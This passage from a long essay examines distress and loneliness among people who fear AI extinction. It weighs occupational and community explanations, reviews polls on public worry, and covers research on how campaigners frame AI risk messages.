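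Johannes Mayer goes further, in a passage that Ruby quotes. He says he has been at peace while contemplating doom, and that people can work hard to prevent it even if they believe nothing they do will make a difference. Believing this is despair, even if it feels peaceful. A critic objected that work with no chance of helping would earn no dignity in Yudkowsky's sense. Ruby was unsure about wanting to be at peace, given the state of the world.

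Someone who stops for six months may be recovering or may have given up. It can be hard for others to tell which, and the person may not know until they try to start again. Not everyone who steps back owes the cause an explanation. The quick guide acknowledges that a person may simply have nothing to contribute at the moment.

### Steady, and still alone

Most of this can be practised alone, so it may do little for loneliness. Owen could keep up his pension, read one story a day and reduce his fear to a bearable level, and his friends would still understand him no better than they did in August. Yudkowsky advises anyone having a breakdown to have it in the bedroom or with a trusted friend, but the second option requires a friend who won't laugh.

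Some of the language might even make loneliness worse. Yudkowsky writes about the fear of being overheard by "people less sane than ourselves". Ruby thinks nearly everyone on Earth looks at the danger too little. A reader who feels cut off may be glad to join the sane people or the Lookers, but for Owen, that would put the sister he has dinner with every Sunday in the other group.

A reader of the quick guide looked to history instead, listing wars, famines, plagues and genocides in which people had expected to lose everyone they knew, and concluded, "I'm not alone in worrying about the future." Greenberg thinks in a similar way about his grandfather, who had good reason to fear that the Nazis would take over the world and went to fight them. Seen this way, people worried about AI have something in common with anyone who has been afraid for the people they love, whatever the cause. This doesn't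 give Owen someone to talk to this evening, but it might make him more willing to talk to his sister.

The woman who felt she was living on a different clock might get more from an essay by Sarah, which Ruby also discusses. Sarah describes a Fast World, where AI will transform everything within a few years, and a Slow World, where there is always more time. She argues that people trying to reduce the danger should work in the Fast World but not live in it. Someone who did that could spend an evening discussing a friend's summer plans with sincere interest. Ruby doesn't object to setting the fear aside for a while, but is wary of habitually avoiding it and would rather learn to value friendships that may not last long.

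For loneliness, Greenberg advises people to stop trying to convince friends and family, and instead tell them what it is like to think about AI all day and find it disturbing. A friend who rejects the argument about AI can still respond to that. Rodriguez doubted that this would work on everyone she knew, since some would probably just think she was "kind of insane". But when Owen's friend asked whether he was getting enough sleep, he wasn't, and saying so might have been a better start than the argument about AI.

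### Whether bleak posts should offer something to do

A prediction that everyone will die is harder to cope with for someone reading alone late at night. On an effective altruism forum, someone asked people who post pessimistically about AI to also give readers something to do. A supporter argued that despair makes people give up and wait for disaster, and that moral outrage at AI companies would be more useful, although it can also encourage tribalism and violence.

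Another person disagreed, caring more about whether people on the forum could find out what was true than about how the forum made them feel. They argued that a writer who sincerely believes nothing will work would have to invent a task or keep quiet. Yudkowsky had made a similar case in his post. He had tried for a while to avoid saying things that might cause panic, and it hadn't helped. He thought that if humanity had any chance, it would be partly because people had talked plainly about the danger.

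The request and the objection are easier to reconcile if what a post suggests doing can be for the reader's own sake. Ruby's quick guide told people to take their time and be gentle with themselves, without softening the forecast. But if every post had to include a suggestion, writers would probably just paste in a link to a petition.

One reader who replied to the quick guide had long followed the forum without any technical training. As far as this reader could tell, most of its commenters thought they were going to die and that the dignified response was to quit their job and borrow money for a degree in machine learning. Others quickly explained that nobody needed the loans or the degree, and pointed to grants and free career advice. That gave the reader something to do, but still no way to judge whether the forecast was right.

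## The view that the job or the community causes much of the distress

The reader who thought they might have to borrow money for a degree was worried about their career as well as extinction. Some critics think ordinary career worries explain much of the distress in the AI safety field, which they see as stressful in much the same way as working at a university. Others blame the AI risk community, saying its members frighten one another and mistake their fear for insight.

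Both criticisms concern why people are distressed, not whether AI is dangerous. A researcher may be miserable mainly because her grant is ending, even if AI is on course to kill everyone. She may also lie awake worrying about extinction even if AI is harmless and her job is secure.

### PhD students and AI safety researchers

In a 2026 debate on an effective altruism forum, Zsolt Kelly-Bene argued that AI safety jobs cause much of the distress because the field attracts ambitious young people and makes them compete for status, with long hours, poor boundaries and uncertain careers. People in that position tend to struggle whatever they work on. Kelly-Bene wrote that the idea that they suffer because they carry the fate of humanity is "surely partly true, but it's also flattering", which gives them a reason to overrate it. If the distress comes mostly from ordinary job pressures, employers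 can start with what other workplaces have tried instead of inventing special support.

Kelly-Bene used GPT to find figures on early-career academics to compare with Greenberg's survey. The anxiety and depression figures come from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which pooled earlier studies of PhD students. The rest come from individual surveys, two of them by the journal *Nature*.

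| Challenge | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics | Who the academics were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% had work–life balance among their top five concerns | 6,320 PhD students (*Nature*, 2019) |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% often had imposter thoughts | 302 Australian PhD students |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% had clinically significant symptoms | 15,626 PhD students (Satinsky and colleagues) |
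| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely | 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression | 23,469 PhD students (Satinsky and colleagues) |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving research over work-related mental health | 7,600 postdocs (*Nature*) |

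The questions were very different, which is part of the reason the two columns look alike. A student could rank work–life balance fifth out of five and still be counted in the 78 percent. The Berlin researchers and the postdocs answered during the pandemic, when many people were lonely and six in ten of the postdocs thought their career prospects had got worse.

The anxiety figures in the table, three times as high for people in high-stakes work as for PhD students, are not directly comparable. Greenberg's respondents ticked "anxiety or worry" on a list, whereas the students had to score above a cut-off on a screening questionnaire. Clinical illness is the closest to a like-for-like measure, and academics may even be worse off on it, since few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to be clinically ill. Satinsky and colleagues report that screening questionnaires yield about twice as many cases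 of depression as clinical interviews, but halving their 24 percent estimate for PhD students would still leave about one in eight with depression.

*Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger review, covers 138,446 people, nearly all of them doctoral students. About 30 percent scored above the cut-off for depression, and about the same share did for anxiety, at least two to three times the rates among other people their age. On a 100-point scale of severity, studies that recruited volunteers averaged about 36, while studies that sampled at random or surveyed everyone averaged nearly 18 points lower. Greenberg's team also recruited volunteers, so a random sample of people in high-stakes work might look considerably healthier.

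*Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* found that students who felt like impostors were more likely to be lonely, anxious and depressed. People who fear being found out may avoid colleagues or hide how their work is going. Impostor syndrome was the second most common complaint in Greenberg's survey, so it might cause some of the loneliness there. If it does, a friend who understood AI timelines would do little to relieve that loneliness.

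These figures make it hard to argue that people in AI safety are unusually distressed compared with other ambitious people early in their careers, but they can't show that the two groups are distressed for the same reasons.

### Plenty of money, few permanent jobs

Someone else in the debate drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with academia, which is notorious for low pay, insecure jobs and producing more PhDs than it can employ. This person argued that AI safety is comparatively well funded and lacks those pressures, yet its workers report similar or worse problems, so something else must be adding to their distress, such as years of thinking about catastrophe. They also thought universities were a poor place to look for remedies, since universities have known about their own crisis for decades without solving it. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*,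 the post about Bella and Ezra, the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov similarly attributes his clients' problems to the fact that AI safety "is not an ordinary field to work in".

The reply depends on AI safety offering secure work, and Kelly-Bene answered that for many people it doesn't. Nobody seems to have published a count of people in the field with permanent jobs. A 2025 estimate counted about 1,100 full-time posts at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, but that is probably a few thousand too low. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Fellowships are often part-time or last a few months, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that temporary places make up a large part of the field.

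MATS, a well-known fellowship for new AI safety researchers, accepted about 15 percent of applicants around 2024 and more recently between 4 and 7 percent. About three-quarters of its fellows now go on to an extension of six to twelve months. In 2024, fellows needed an outside grant to get one. When MATS followed up one cohort of 18 people five months after their extensions, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Hiring managers mostly want senior people who need little supervision.

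Postdocs usually have a year or more between applications, whereas someone in AI safety may have to apply again after ten weeks. Kelly-Bene concedes that some fellowships pay well. MATS says about 80 percent of its alumni stay in the field, which Kelly-Bene takes as a sign that they move from one temporary position to the next. That is possible, but only about one in five of 647 alumni of nine fellowships had done a second fellowship, and nobody knows how many of the others found steady work.

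The job and the belief may be hard to separate. Another person in the debate pointed out that the stress and the hard work both come from the conviction that the stakes are enormous and too few others are helping, which leads people to change careers and work long hours. A historian whose contract runs out can decide that the profession isn't worth it. Ivanov, who does AI governance research as well as therapy, found the competition fierce, though also a lot of fun, and thought of doing something else. But in a dialogue with Meindertsma, he compares this to having dinner while his house is on fire. For someone like him, the belief makes it harder to leave a bad job, and the job's insecurity gives him more to worry about.

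### Would secure work help?

If insecure work causes much of the distress, people should feel better when they get permanent jobs. Nobody has checked this in AI safety, and the evidence from other kinds of work is mixed.

Some research on employment conditions fits this view. *Postdoctoral researchers' perspectives on working conditions and equal opportunities in German academia* cites a 2022 survey in which 13 percent of postdocs on stipends or fellowships had fairly severe symptoms of depression, compared with 6 to 10 percent of those with employment contracts. In Denmark, *Mental illness rates among employees with fixed-term versus permanent employment contracts* found that fixed-term employees were more likely than permanent employees to take psychiatric drugs or need hospital treatment for conditions such as anxiety.

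But people who are already unwell may be more likely to end up in temporary work. Studies that follow the same people over time can help separate this effect from any harm caused by the work itself, and *Involuntary temporary work and mental health medications* calls their results inconclusive. Two Australian studies found no connection and a British one found no lasting harm, while studies in Italy and the United States did find harm. Feeling insecure may matter more than the type of contract. *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health* cites a review in which people who felt their job was insecure had about one and a half times the odds of later mental ill health. By contrast, a Finnish study of more than 100,000 public employees found no link between fixed-term contracts and sick leave or early retirement due to depression.

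Dreisoerner and colleagues blame short contracts and the shortage of permanent posts for much of the distress among young academics, partly because individual traits such as gender explained so little of it. But they didn't compare people on different contracts. They used AI language models to group countries roughly by working conditions, and the groups didn't differ significantly.

A funder could test the idea by giving a randomly chosen half of its new grantees two years of funding instead of six months, and asking all of them how they are doing after a year. Greenberg's team could also compare respondents who work on AI with those who work on global health, if it recorded each respondent's field. If expecting extinction adds to distress, the AI group should be more distressed than global health workers whose jobs are equally insecure.

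No result of this kind would explain Owen's distress, because he has a steady job as a surveyor and has never applied for a fellowship. The occupational criticism may explain a lot of the burnout and guilt among people who work in the field, but it explains very little of the fear a newcomer feels at the news. It also doesn't address the danger itself, since companies would go on training the same models even if every AI safety researcher had a permanent contract.

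### "Here's the exit"

The other criticism applies to people like Owen. In November 2022 Valentine, who had spent years in the LessWrong community, posted *Here's the exit* on the site for readers who were terrified of AI and wanted to stop feeling that way. He had been through this himself in 2015 and 2016, and it ended in severe depression.

In Valentine's theory, a person starts with a painful feeling in the body that they can't bear, often an old fear that has nothing to do with AI. They drown it out by thinking very hard about something urgent, and AI risk suits this well because the problem is huge and never finished. The original pain remains, so they have to keep going back, much as an alcoholic goes back to drink. Frightened people also alarm the people they talk to, and before long the members of a whole forum are keeping one another alarmed. Valentine remembers how epic it all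 felt, when even the way a workshop dealt with its rubbish seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive.

He offers a test based on the body's emergency systems, which prepare it to fight or run within minutes. Nobody's survival depends on what they do about AI in the next few minutes, so he writes that someone whose heart is racing in front of a laptop is "hallucinating", even if their thoughts about AI are correct. His remedy, which he warns is slow, is to pause whenever those thoughts come up, notice the breath, the feet and whatever the body is feeling, and then carry on with the day.

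Greenberg also thinks that constant alarm is bad for people, but he treats it as an unhelpful response to a real danger. Valentine thinks people use the danger, whether real or not, as an excuse for a fear that comes from somewhere else. He says several times that he isn't denying the risk and that the arguments for it may be correct. But he claims that nobody can do much about the real problem until they have dealt with their own fear.

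### What readers made of it

The post drew 178 comments. Some readers recognised themselves in it. One said it would have been tremendously good advice for their younger self, though they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another had spent a lot of time escaping into thoughts about AI strategy and had been afraid to stop, because their standing among friends depended on it. Becoming more secure in the rest of their social life helped this person more than looking inward.

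Other readers did not recognise themselves in Valentine's description. One, whose inner experience was nothing like Valentine's, wrote, "And yet, I still believe AGI is likely to wipe out humanity". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks.) Another had deliberately pictured the end of the world to see how they would react, and had felt a calm sadness instead of panic.

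Many critics objected to the word "you". One wrote that a post saying some people are terrified for reasons unrelated to AI would have been valuable, but that Valentine had told everyone who felt stressed that they were living in an illusion. The diagnosis is also hard to argue with, since Valentine attributes the wish for an answer about the real danger to the addiction. Another critic noted that the same diagnosis could be given to a devoted Red Sox fan.

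A third tested the rule about minutes with a puzzle in which someone is locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying every combination at one per second would take about 28 hours. Nothing depends on the next few minutes, but the person should start now. A defender of the post replied that a pounding heart doesn't help anyone work through combinations. Both points seem right, in that Valentine has a good case against panic but his rule is no guide to how urgent a problem is.

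Valentine's weakest claim is that people must deal with their fear before they work on AI risk. People have presumably done a great deal of good work while frightened, and a reader who set out to heal first might never finish. Valentine answered that he meant one particular pattern, not every old wound, but he still saw basically no point in working on AI risk while that pattern remained. One reader who already used similar body-based methods felt so awful and helpless while skimming the post that they stopped reading.

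The comments show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Readers suggested ways to find out, such as a survey listing a dozen signs of it, or an experiment in which a group in "doom mode" and a calm group work on the same research problem. Nobody seems to have tried either.

### Special knowledge and being needed

A group can also make fear rewarding without anyone intending to. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that people find it extremely attractive to think they know something important to the fate of the world. He sees the same appeal in many other fields. This belief gives people a purpose and connects them to others who share it. Someone who came to doubt it could lose friends, which gives them a reason to keep believing that is unrelated to AI.

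Status can work the same way. In a community that admires hard work, Greenberg said, people may start competing over "who can grind themselves the hardest", well past the point where anyone admires it. Luisa Rodriguez admitted that she wants to work hard partly so that others will look up to her. One of Valentine's readers had watched friends compete over who was more worried, each implying that greater alarm meant greater intelligence. *EA is bad for mental health* blames a different norm, effective altruism's demand to do the most good possible, and suggests that this may feed shame and feelings of being an impostor among people who never really shared it.

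The most bitter account comes from someone who left a job working with children after reading groups and a fellowship convinced them that effective altruism needed them. They were unproductive and unhappy for years, but stayed partly because others were suffering and still working. They then found that they could no longer do their old job as well. They would give about a third of their net worth to undo the career change. They recall an organiser who worked on AI saying "That would be stupid!" when someone suggested giving up projects that were unproductive and making them miserable. This person wants groups to ask newcomers how anxious and agreeable they are, and to argue against a career change for anyone who scores high on either.

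Outside critics object to the message itself. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that well-funded organisations promote fear of extinction and that the media amplify it. Pew's polls show public worry about AI levelling off after 2023 while the campaigns kept growing, which suggests that the campaigns are not its main source. But the polls are only a weak test of her argument because they don't measure worry about extinction separately.

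### A cult can be right

One reader of *Here's the exit* wrote that if they had read about the forum in a book about doomsday cults, they would have dismissed its members as lunatics. There have been many such cults, some with elaborate theories, and the world has not ended.

That record is a fair reason to be suspicious of a new prophecy before hearing the evidence, but it can't replace looking at the evidence, because a group's habits don't affect what an AI system will do. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. A smoker who quits because of a nightmare about cancer has a poor reason for quitting, but is still right that smoking causes cancer.

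People who worry about AI can make the same mistake. Meindertsma and Ivanov spend much of their dialogue explaining why others don't worry. They mention denial, habit and wishful thinking, and Ivanov's mother, who told him she wanted to believe he was wrong. This may describe her accurately, but AI could still be safe. To their credit, they say at the start that a pair of sceptics could have an equally interesting conversation about the delusions of people like them.

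The cause of the distress does matter in one way, because Owen can't check most of the technical arguments and relies partly on how many thoughtful people are alarmed. If many of them are alarmed because their friends are, he has fewer independent opinions than he thought. One commenter on Valentine's post worried about this because everyone on the forum seemed to be adopting shorter timelines without enough evidence. If that is happening, Owen should give less weight to the number of frightened people and more to things like METR's report, but this wouldn't be a reason to think that AI is safe.

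### Does fear grow with time in the community?

If the community generates the fear, people should become more frightened the longer they spend in it, and calmer when they leave. The few personal accounts available don't fit this pattern neatly. Joep Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for seven years without feeling afraid. Then he saw GPT-4, pictured what might go wrong in his own life, and cried every few days for about two months. Ivanov had panic attacks in 2022, when he first became interested in the subject, after reading a conversation with a Google chatbot. An AI system set off the fear in both cases, though ideas from the community may have shaped how the two men interpreted what they saw.

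People can also develop this kind of fear without a community. One of Valentine's readers wrote that "there was no gamemaster" when they understood, at age five, that everyone they loved would die and that the universe would end. The fear was at times completely incapacitating, and adults' reassurances didn't work.

Anxious people may also be more likely to join. Ivanov describes himself as somewhat anxious and thinks this contributes to his sense that he has to act. Several people who know the LessWrong community well believe that its members have more mental health problems than average. One suggested that people who pursue strange ideas despite what others think are more likely to have had such problems already, and to admit to them. In that case, a survey would find a distressed community even if joining it did no harm. A survey of people who have stayed for ten years could instead understate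 the harm, because those who were harmed may have left.

Anna Salamon has talked to a few hundred people as they came to take the idea of an AI-transformed future seriously. She guesses that this often disrupts a person's life more than losing a childhood religion does. Some no longer knew whether they were allowed to buy a cup of cocoa when the money might help save the world. Her observation doesn't show whether the idea or the community caused the distress, because the people she met had taken in the idea and the community's ideals together.

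The CBT Lab's results are weak evidence against the simplest version of this view, since participants felt better on average while many of them became more committed to effective altruism. But they were learning therapy techniques, which is not how most people in the AI safety community spend their time.

MATS could run a better test, because it rejects more than nine in ten applicants, many of them capable researchers. It could ask all applicants how distressed they are and how likely they think a catastrophe is, then ask again a year later and compare those who just got in with those who just missed out. If the job market is the main problem, fellows should be less distressed, since they get an income and some standing. But they also spend months surrounded by people who worry about AI, which should leave them more frightened if the community is the main problem.

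## Are worried people as alone as they feel?

A MATS fellow works alongside other people who worry about extinction. Owen has to judge how common the worry is from what people say at football and over Sunday dinner, where the subject never comes up unless he raises it. Opinion polls suggest that many people share his worry, though the number varies enormously with the question asked.

### From 27 percent to 73 percent

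The lowest recent figure is 27 percent, the share of registered American voters polled in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) who said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The highest is 73 percent, the share of Americans in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) who were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

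Two other polls fall in between. YouGov ran one for Yahoo, which SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes. Public First ran the other for *Politico*. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, gives the fullest breakdown of the *Politico* poll's results in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), and the total matches the 63 percent in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

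| Poll | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | 1,770 U.S. adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | 1,770 U.S. adults | How likely is AI to advance beyond human control? | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May 29 to June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
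| Public First for *Politico*, September 13 to 15, 2026 | Americans, online | How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
| Quinnipiac University, September 30, 2026 | U.S. adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

(The questions are paraphrased.)

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could give these pollsters honest answers that seem to conflict. They might say they are very concerned, because 5 percent is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, but also call the risk moderate and extinction unlikely.

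News events may also explain some of the difference. The Argument's poll came before the Hugging Face incident. The *Politico* poll began five days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

A better guide to change over time is YouGov's repeated question about how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 the share had fallen to 36 percent of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov (2025) found that it rose again after March 2025. The latest results, in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, show that concern has risen among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent but has barely changed among conservatives,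 going from 45 to 44 percent. A worried person whose friends are mostly conservative may therefore have no more friends who share the worry than in 2023.

### The reported fall from 67 to 36 percent

Some campaigners say the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to build public pressure for responsible AI, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years.

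The two figures are probably not comparable. Seismic interviewed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. A single round of interviews can't measure a two-year fall, so the 67 percent presumably comes from another poll, which may have asked a different question or covered different countries. *On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025) does not list the fall among its key findings. Seismic's own staff have also described the trend differently. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites the same survey, among others, to support the claim that concern about loss of control is holding steady at around 60 percent.

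YouGov's figures show a dip between 2023 and 2024, so concern may really have fallen for a while, but they don't support the idea that it halved and stayed that low.

### Agreeing, caring and turning up

Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, while about 2 percent thought it was likely and included AI. So about 7 percent of those who thought extinction was likely put AI in their top two, hardly more than among voters in general.

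This ranking probably misses some private fear. A voter can lie awake over AI and still name the cost of living, because that is what they want the government to fix. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

If Owen's dozen friends were a random sample of these voters, about three of them would think extinction likely, and there would be only a 2 percent chance that none did. But the chance that even one of them also ranked AI among their top two issues would be roughly one in five. So Owen could easily have several friends who agree with him but none who feels the way he does.

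Owen is British, and his friends aren't a random sample of the British public. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April and found that 41 percent were afraid of AI and 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity. Fear of AI could mean many things, but it would at least give Owen a way to start a conversation.

Far more people support limits on AI than rank it highly among the issues that concern them. YouGov (2026) found that 75 percent of 1,099 American adults wanted more regulation, including 48 percent who wanted much more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little. Quinnipiac University reported that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems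 until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the *Politico* poll, 48 percent favoured a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue.

People can want these limits without sharing Owen's fear. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

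Very few people protest. Twenty-seven percent of registered voters would be more than 40 million Americans, but a March protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Most people never protest about anything, so the low turnout doesn't show that the other 40 million were insincere. Still, the polls would be little comfort to the man from the bar mitzvah, who complained about people who accept a terrible fact and do nothing.

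### Ten people in a pub

People may also misjudge one another. In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately hold a view, but each wrongly believes that few others do.

Suppose ten people go to the pub after football, and six of them privately fear that AI could kill everyone. Each of the six would happily talk about it if somebody else brought it up, but nobody does, so they discuss the match. Each sees nine people who seem untroubled and concludes that nobody else is worried. All six are wrong, and each helps to mislead the other five by keeping quiet. If one of them spoke up, the others could join in, and within minutes they would all know they weren't alone.

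The evening would look the same if Owen really were the only one worried, so he can't learn much from the silence and has to ask. When he asked in August, one friend laughed. The laugh is some evidence that the friend wasn't worried, but people also laugh at things that make them uneasy. It also gave anyone who overheard it a new reason to say nothing.

The best-known recent evidence of this kind of mistake is about climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (2022), Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of Americans supported several major climate policies. Actual support ranged from 66 to 80 percent, but the average guesses were between 37 and 43 percent. Participants also underestimated how many Americans were worried about climate change.

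The finding may not carry over to AI. It is mostly about policies, so the closest equivalent would be people underestimating support for safety standards. Supporting those standards is easier to admit to than fearing extinction. The AI polls described here report only people's own views. To detect pluralistic ignorance, a pollster would also have to ask respondents how many out of 100 Americans they expect to give the same answer as they did.

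Some worried people could be making the opposite mistake. Someone who spends every evening on LessWrong might overestimate how many people expect a catastrophe, then be shocked by their family's reaction. Some friends are quiet because they haven't heard the news, not because they are hiding their worry. When the research firm Engagious described the Hugging Face attack to focus groups in August, most participants had never heard of it.

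### Denial, or a badly chosen message

PauseAI thinks people resist the subject of AI risk because it is frightening and hard to take in. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, it says most people first respond with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and often feel fear only after a long time. The ridicule then keeps others from saying they are worried. The AI researcher Jeff Clune recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried".

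PauseAI also blames normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate a possible disaster and expect life to go on as usual. It cites the attacks of September 11, 2001, when survivors waited an average of six minutes before leaving the towers and about 1,000 people stopped to shut down their computers or finish other office tasks. The idea of extinction also conflicts with comfortable beliefs, such as that sensible people are in charge and that one's children will grow old. People may find it easier to believe that the scientists warning them want attention or belong to a cult.

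This account might help Owen feel less hurt. PauseAI tells its readers to be patient with people in denial, who it says aren't stupid or doing it on purpose. It also acknowledges that failed doomsday predictions give newcomers a fair reason to doubt.

The account is weak because it can treat any disagreement as denial. People in the towers had felt or heard that something was wrong, but someone who hears about AI risk in a pub and then goes home to bed may be in denial or may have considered the argument and rejected it. Owen could find out which by asking his friend what seemed wrong with the argument, but he is less likely to ask if he has already decided that his friend is in denial.

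Trippenbach and colleagues agree with PauseAI that people avoid thinking about death and that nobody has personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. They add that people are bad at imagining exponential growth. But they conclude that campaigners should choose a different message. People in the AI safety community, they note, may be unusually able to think about death and keep functioning, so a warning that moved them to act could put most others off. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI risk.

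### Eighteen messages

They did test which messages people found most persuasive. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw a typical message about three times. Making people choose distinguishes between messages that might all get a high score on a scale of one to ten.

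The jobs theme did best, followed by children, where all three messages did about equally well. Extinction did worst. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but according to the results section, it was worst or second-worst for most groups and came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is only relative, so a message can come last because it doesn't move people or because it moves them slightly less than five other messages do. Respondents also said what would make them act, which is much easier than acting. In the foundation's focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected them with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Only three of the messages were about extinction, and better-worded ones might have ranked higher.

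A randomised trial in Britain found a similar result, though. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58 and extinction scored 14, the lowest of any harm. Extinction has now ranked last in studies from two countries that used different methods.

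Both studies predate the Hugging Face incident, which may have changed people's views. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In late July the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to justify fear of a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers told the story of the Hugging Face attack instead. Risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified.

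The second script also differed in other ways. For example, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. So the attack may not fully explain the result. But the result suggests that people resist the idea of a catastrophe partly because they can't picture how one would start, and that a true story can help them picture it.

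### Saying it plainly

Trippenbach and colleagues single out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as the kind of message that may set off people's defences against thinking about death. Nate Soares, who wrote the book of that name with Yudkowsky, takes nearly the opposite view. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people who work on AI risk should say what they believe. He says listeners tend to treat extinction as a shameful topic if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious problem.

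The message tests can't refute this, because written messages have no tone of voice. But Soares relies mainly on his own experience of such conversations, and people who agree to talk to a well-known author are probably more receptive than Owen's friends. His advice is also hard to follow for someone who has already been laughed at.

A team of three from ControlAI spoke plainly to British parliamentarians about the risk of extinction and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to publicly back AI safety measures. A legislator who has set aside time for a briefing can ask questions, unlike someone glancing at a slogan. Nobody briefed a comparable group about jobs instead, so it is unclear whether the legislators responded to the subject or to the meeting itself. Signing a statement also requires little of a legislator.

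In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against some people's worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is already causing.

The dispute is therefore mostly about what builds a large movement. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, told Transformer that campaigners should "take side roads to get to the destination" by joining people who are worried about their children or a nearby data centre. Sherman's own involvement, however, began with extinction risk, when he read an article in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that campaigns on everything would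 eventually stop campaigning on extinction, and that a badly run one could squander experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI regardless, and will leave out the concerns of anyone who avoids politics.

### Allies who don't share the fear

A campaign needs millions of people to care a little, so it makes sense for campaigners to talk about jobs, but Owen needs one or two people who understand why he can't sleep. If he told all twelve of his friends about his fear and eleven changed the subject, he would still have someone to talk to, even though a campaigner would call that a failure.

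Talking about jobs or children could bring Owen many allies who don't share his deepest fear. In an online debate about which harms campaigners should stress, one person wrote that they were seriously concerned about smaller harms from AI but thought the risk of extinction was massively overblown. They would join a movement about harms that are already visible, but not one only about extinction. Owen could campaign beside this person and still feel just as lonely. Such alliances can extend to specific policies, since participants in the Engagious focus groups supported the same six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

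Working with allies like these still has some value for Owen. People who trust each other can raise awkward subjects more easily, and someone already uneasy about AI needs less persuading. The script that worked in August began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face attack, and only then the risk that AI might threaten humanity on its own. He could follow the same order with his sister, as long as he is really interested in what worries her. If she suspects he is only using her worries about children to start a speech about extinction, she will probably stop sharing them.

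Choosing the most popular message can also hide how many people fear extinction. Suppose the six people in the pub have all read the message tests, and each decides to talk about jobs because extinction puts people off. They would agree about nearly everything, and each would go home believing he was the only one afraid of dying. Campaigners who never mention extinction in public may likewise gain supporters while making the fear look rarer than it is.

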